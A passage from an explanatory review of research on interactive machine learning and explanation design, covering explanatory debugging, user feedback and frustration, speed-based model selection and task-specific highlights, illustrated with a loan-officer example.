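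He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something more deeply than they do. That would fit the results, and people who rated their understanding higher also tended to rely on the AI more. But every chatbot kept the recommendation visible, and most of its answers explained why the model had made it, so people may simply have read one side of the case at length. The chatbot that took up people's own reasons was inspired by evaluative AI, but it was a weak test of that approach, which usually withholds the recommendation. That chatbot did not significantly change trust or reliance compared with the simplest one.

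Conversation was also slow. The chatbot with fixed questions added 30 minutes per session, or about 3 minutes per loan, and the language-model version added 4 minutes per loan. Part of the delay may have been waiting, since the language-model version made an average of 13 calls to the model per loan. Participants also had to view at least two explanations each time. If the 5-point difference in accuracy between the simplest chatbot and the recommendation alone were real, each additional correct decision would take an extra hour. Using the chatbot for all 200 of a day's applications would take an officer ten extra hours, but using it for five unusual ones would take 15 minutes.

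People might ask better questions when they can choose which cases to ask about. Neither study shows whether they do, because neither followed people using such a system in their own work.

### Correcting the words a model uses

In explanatory debugging, the user reads an explanation, finds something wrong and corrects the model through the same display, whereas asking a question leaves the model unchanged. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, calls explanatory debugging the first framework to use explanations explicitly in this way. The corrections also apply to later cases, unlike the comments people made on steps in a chatbot's reasoning in Schröppel's experiment.

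*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) presents EluciDebug, an email program that sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words that influenced the prediction, with larger type for stronger evidence and a colour for each sport. A separate chart shows every word the model uses, with a bar for each sport. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

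The model estimates how typical a word is of hockey emails from the emails already in that folder:

chance of the word = (virtual + actual occurrences of the word) ÷ (virtual + actual occurrences of all the model's words).

A virtual occurrence is an extra appearance that the program adds to its count of a word in a folder's emails. Each word normally gets one, so that a word that appears in none of the emails does not get a probability of zero. Dragging a bar up increases the number of virtual occurrences.

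For example, suppose the model uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder, and "ice" occurs once in each. Its chance is (1 + 1) ÷ (10 + 40) = 0.04 for both sports, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A user who knows that "ice" suggests hockey drags the hockey bar up until the word has seven virtual occurrences. Its chance for hockey becomes (7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 46) = 0.143, and each "ice" in an email now multiplies the odds of hockey by about 3.6. To get the same result without the bar, the user would have to find and label hockey emails containing six more occurrences of the word.

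The researchers also tried to make corrections reversible and their effects visible. Users can undo any number of changes to the words with a button. Arrows show which predictions became more or less certain after each change, and a grey background marks those that flipped. The program starts with only ten words because using up to 50 did not make the model more accurate in their tests.

### Fewer examples, but not much less time

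Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The model started with five labelled emails per sport, and another 1,185 emails were unlabelled. Forty people used the full program, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only put emails in the right folder.

The table reports the model's accuracy as an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model puts the wrong emails in a folder or misses ones that belong there.

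| Average result | Explanations and word changes | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Emails labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | Not possible |
| F1 score at the end of the session | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score if the model used every word in the labelled emails | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the model, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with explanations ended the session with a better model than the other group. Each of their changes raised the F1 score by 0.34 points out of 100, compared with 0.16 for each label from the other group. Kulesza and colleagues therefore describe the corrections made with explanations as up to twice as efficient.

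The explanations reduced the number of actions needed more than the time. The group with explanations made about 108 changes in half an hour, one every 17 seconds, while the other group labelled an email every 10 seconds. Multiplying the averages gives a total improvement only about a quarter larger for the group with explanations.

The fourth row shows when plain labelling is better. When the researchers later rebuilt both groups' models to use every word in the labelled emails, not just the short list, the models from the group that had labelled 182 emails performed better. Correcting words is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as when a bank has just introduced a new type of loan and has few outcomes to learn from. A bank with 20 years of records probably gains more from using them than from corrections.

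People rated the full program, which had additional information and controls, as more helpful (4.8 against 4.3 out of 6), and NASA-TLX scores showed no evidence of a difference in workload. Unlike someone reading the explanation of a loan decision, they were there to improve the model, and using the explanation was part of that task.

The difference in understanding is harder to interpret because only the group that had used explanations received a chart of the model's important words for the final test. In that test, people predicted how the model would sort new messages and gave the reason. Most of the advantage of the group with the chart came from questions about less obvious words, which the chart would have helped them answer. They scored 6.8 out of 8 on these questions, compared with 2.8 for the other group. Most people in both groups failed every question about the effect of folder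 size, although the full program explained it on each message.

The experiment also changed two things at once by giving one group both the explanations and the ability to change words, so it can't show whether people needed the explanations to make good corrections.

### Seeing a fault without being able to fix it

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) varied explanations and feedback separately. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people recruited online, who were asked to imagine sorting their boss's emails about hockey and baseball. Each person saw a model's predictions for 20 emails, and half also saw the three most influential words highlighted. In addition, a third of participants could give no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected each prediction, and a third named the three words that the model should use.

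The first experiment used a model that was right on 76.5% of emails in a separate test, and the second used one that was right on 94.4%. The next table shows the share of people who said they would feel frustrated if they used the model for this job.

| Feedback | Weaker model, no explanation | Weaker model, explanation | Better model, no explanation | Better model, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
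| None | 50% | 73% | 7% | 23% |
| Correct the prediction | 27% | 62% | 20% | 27% |
| Name the important words | 23% | 48% | 20% | 10% |

With the weaker model, explanations significantly increased frustration, and the chance to give feedback significantly reduced it. People who saw explanations but could not give feedback were the most frustrated. With the better model, the differences were not significant.

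An obvious reason is that the highlighted words exposed the model's faults. It was trained on only 16 emails, so it had learned to use many words that have little to do with either sport, and 77% of the words that people suggested were not among its top three. A wrong prediction alone shows people that the model made a mistake, but if they also see that it relied on an irrelevant word, they know what they would change and may resent being unable to change it.

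The experiment supports the first part of this account better than the second. Explanations increased frustration by 23 percentage points among people who could not give feedback, compared with 35 and 25 points among people who could. If being unable to act were the main problem, the increase should have been largest for people without feedback, but there was no statistical sign that the effect of explanations depended on whether people could give it. People's comments were mostly about how poor the model was. Feedback improved the experience and visible faults worsened it, and people with explanations but no feedback saw the faults without getting the benefit of feedback.

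People who were asked to suggest words to the better model, but saw no explanations, trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw explanations. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that similar systems both provide explanations and let users give feedback.

The researchers applied the feedback to the model only after the study was over. Participants believed the update would come after the session, so their ratings reflected the experience of giving feedback and not the results.

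| | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| After 20 labels | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| After about 60 words | 86.2% | 95.8% |

Corrections improved the models by nearly the same amount whether or not the people making them had seen explanations, with a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points. For this task, people did not need to see the model's reasons to suggest useful words, probably because anyone who knows a little about hockey can name some. They would need an explanation more if they had to find an unexpected fault, such as a model that relied on the sender's name.

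The value of corrections also falls quickly as the model improves. If naming three words takes 20 seconds, doing so for 20 emails takes nearly 7 minutes. That work would prevent 97 mistakes in the next 1,000 emails with the weaker model, or one for every 4 seconds of effort, but only 14 with the better model, or one for every 29 seconds. It may still be worthwhile with the better model, but users would notice much less improvement.

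### What users expect after a correction

People can also think they have corrected a model when they have not. In the first experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, 47% of participants who had given no feedback expected the model to improve. When they saw an email that the model had got wrong earlier, 53% predicted that the model would now get it right. Some thought such systems simply improve with use. Explanations did not significantly change these expectations.

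A bank officer who corrects the same mistake every day may assume that the model is learning from it and stop checking, even though nobody has set the model up to learn from these corrections. The screen should therefore show whether a correction changes this case, later cases or nothing.

In the officer's example, the missed payment was the bank's own error, so the right correction is to remove it from that applicant's record and run the model again. If she instead reduced the weight of missed payments, the model would treat every other applicant's missed payments more leniently. EluciDebug avoids part of this problem because each person adjusts a model for their own email, and an undo button is enough if a change goes wrong. A bank would need someone to test a change before it affected thousands of applicants, which adds work that neither experiment measured.

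Both experiments by Smith-Renner and colleagues took place in single sessions on a sorting task with clear answers, so they don't show whether people would keep correcting a model for months. Nearly all participants said that being able to give feedback was important, but saying so in a questionnaire takes little effort.

### Letting speed choose the model

People can also influence explanations without correcting anything, if designers observe them using different models. The experiments on rules about aliens timed people to find out what makes a rule slow to read. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) used similar timings to choose the model.

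Their method looks for the model M with the highest value of

p(data | M) × p(M).

The first factor measures how well the model fits the data, for example how probable it makes the outcomes of past loans. The second, p(M), is a preference among models that does not depend on the fit. Designers often use it to favour models with few parts, because they assume people find those easier. Lage, Ross and colleagues instead measured how quickly people could use a model, and gave a higher p(M) to models that people could use quickly.

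A computer can check how well thousands of models fit the data, but timing people is expensive. The method therefore first collects a varied set of models that fit well. It then times people on a few of them, uses the results to estimate how fast people would be with similar models, and picks the most promising model to test next.

The following figures are invented. They set p(M) in proportion to 60 minus the average time in seconds.

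| Model | Relative fit | Average time | Preference from speed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large decision tree | 1.0 | 50 s | 10 | 10 |
| Medium decision tree | 0.9 | 20 s | 40 | 36 |
| Two short rules | 0.2 | 8 s | 52 | 10.4 |

The medium tree is the best choice because it loses little fit and saves a lot of time. With real data, differences in fit could easily outweigh differences in speed. If one model makes each outcome 0.1% more probable than another, then over 10,000 independent loans its fit is about 22,000 times better, and no plausible difference in reading time would make up for that. So the designer first has to decide how much accuracy people would be willing to give up, and then treat all models within that margin as about equally good.

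The researchers found signs that people preferred different kinds of simplicity on different datasets. If so, designers cannot rely on a general rule such as "use fewer features" and have to test each task separately.

Test participants do the work instead of everyday users. If times vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, detecting a 5-second difference between two models would take about 250 timings of each. At 30 seconds per timing, testing ten models would take about 21 hours. A model that saved an officer 5 seconds on each of 200 applications a day would save 17 minutes a day, so the time saved would equal the testing time after 75 working days for one officer, or 3 days for a team of 25.

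Speed is an incomplete measure of a good explanation, however. People may be quick because a model is clear or because it gives them nothing to think about. Participants in such tests predict what the model would do. This is a proxy task, and the earlier food experiments found that such tasks can miss differences in how well people catch mistakes. Choosing the model that people predict fastest could even favour explanations that encourage them to accept wrong answers. The experiments used standard datasets and recruited participants, so they don't show what would happen in an office.

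### Selecting what to show, and to whom

Human input can also shorten an explanation without changing the model. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked people which parts of the input mattered for a decision. A system can use a small sample of these judgements to predict what people will consider relevant in new cases and emphasise those parts of the explanation. The judgements can come from the user or from a panel of similar people.

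Their experiments suggest that selective explanations can reduce overreliance and improve decisions, but some of the benefit seemed to come from users giving their own input. If giving input is what helps, a panel cannot give it for them. At 30 seconds each, marking the relevant details in 20 loan applications would take an officer 10 minutes, which is manageable once but a lot to repeat every day.

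Showing only the reasons that people already consider relevant could also hide the most useful warning. Most loan officers would say that an applicant's postcode has nothing to do with whether the applicant can repay. If the model relied on the postcode, an explanation that left it out would make the model look more sensible than it is. A safer design would list the reasons that people consider irrelevant separately, so that users still notice any that strongly affect the model's output.

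Other researchers select the kind of help instead of the content. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used records of earlier decisions to learn a policy, a rule for deciding which help to give a person on each case. The options include giving no help, showing an explanation alone, or showing a recommendation with its explanation. In simplified form, the policy chooses the help that maximises

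estimated chance of a correct decision, given the case, the person and the help.

In the experiments, people who worked with policies trained for accuracy made more accurate decisions than people with other kinds of support. Policies trained to help people learn about the task worked only sometimes. These policies are a more developed version of the idea that a forcing step should appear only where it is likely to improve the decision.

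Users do no extra work on each case, but the policy needs many past decisions with known answers. For example, three kinds of help, two levels of AI confidence and two levels of experience make 12 combinations. If people are right about 80% of the time, estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 decisions per combination, or 3,000 in total. One officer could make that many decisions in 15 days, but the bank might wait years to learn which were right. The bank would also have to vary the help partly at random while collecting the data, or it could mistake the effect of difficult cases for the effect of the help.

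*Adjust for Trust* (2025) bases the choice on a person's current trust in the AI. Its hypothesis is that explanations supporting the AI's answer are useful when trust is low, because they stop people from dismissing good advice, but are likely to cause overreliance if they always appear. Such a system has to estimate trust correctly. If a person's trust is low because the AI has just made several mistakes, a persuasive explanation would overcome a justified doubt.

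### Highlights built for the task

Designers can also ask what information people need to make the decision, whether or not it explains the model. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe two projects by their group at Carnegie Mellon University and its partners. One was the repeated experiment with fraud analysts, and the other was about choosing reviewers for scientific papers submitted to conferences. For each paper, a model lists suitable reviewers with their scores, and a senior reviewer picks one, usually in a hurry.

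The team worked with an expert on peer review to design a simpler version of the task for people who were not senior reviewers. Participants read a short summary and chose the matching article from several candidates. Some saw only the model's scores. Others also saw highlights in the articles, either from general methods such as SHAP or from a method the team had built for this task. The team's method highlighted sentences and phrases that resembled the summary.

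Most people who saw highlights from the general methods believed the highlights were useful, but these people made significantly worse decisions. People who saw the task-specific highlights did better than those who saw general highlights or scores alone. In one example, only a passage about rising river levels distinguished the right article from the others. The task-specific method highlighted that passage, but SHAP did not visibly highlight it.

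The new highlights show where two texts agree, which a person can check directly and would otherwise have to search for, as with the highlighted path through a maze. They do not explain the model, as Chen and Talwalkar point out, but they reduce the work of making the decision, whereas a SHAP chart gives people a second thing to interpret. A fraud screen could also reduce this work by placing a customer's new delivery address next to the old ones, even if the model had given the address little weight.

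In the reviewer task, users gave no input while they worked. An expert helped decide what to highlight, and each new task would need a similar effort. It is also easier to say what matters when matching two texts than when judging whether someone will repay a loan.

Chen and Talwalkar suggest reducing the work of user testing by first training a simulated user, a model that predicts the right answer from everything on the screen. If adding an explanation to its input does not make it more accurate, the explanation probably contains little new information about the answer, and the designer can drop it before recruiting anyone. A simulation of the fraud task agreed with the disappointing results from the analysts. But the model does not reproduce how people think, so even if an explanation makes it more accurate, a busy analyst might not notice the useful information.

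The fraud project was more realistic than most research on human-in-the-loop designs, but it tested fixed explanations. The successful highlights were tested less realistically, on a substitute task with substitute users. In 2023, the team was planning to try them in a more realistic peer-review setting.
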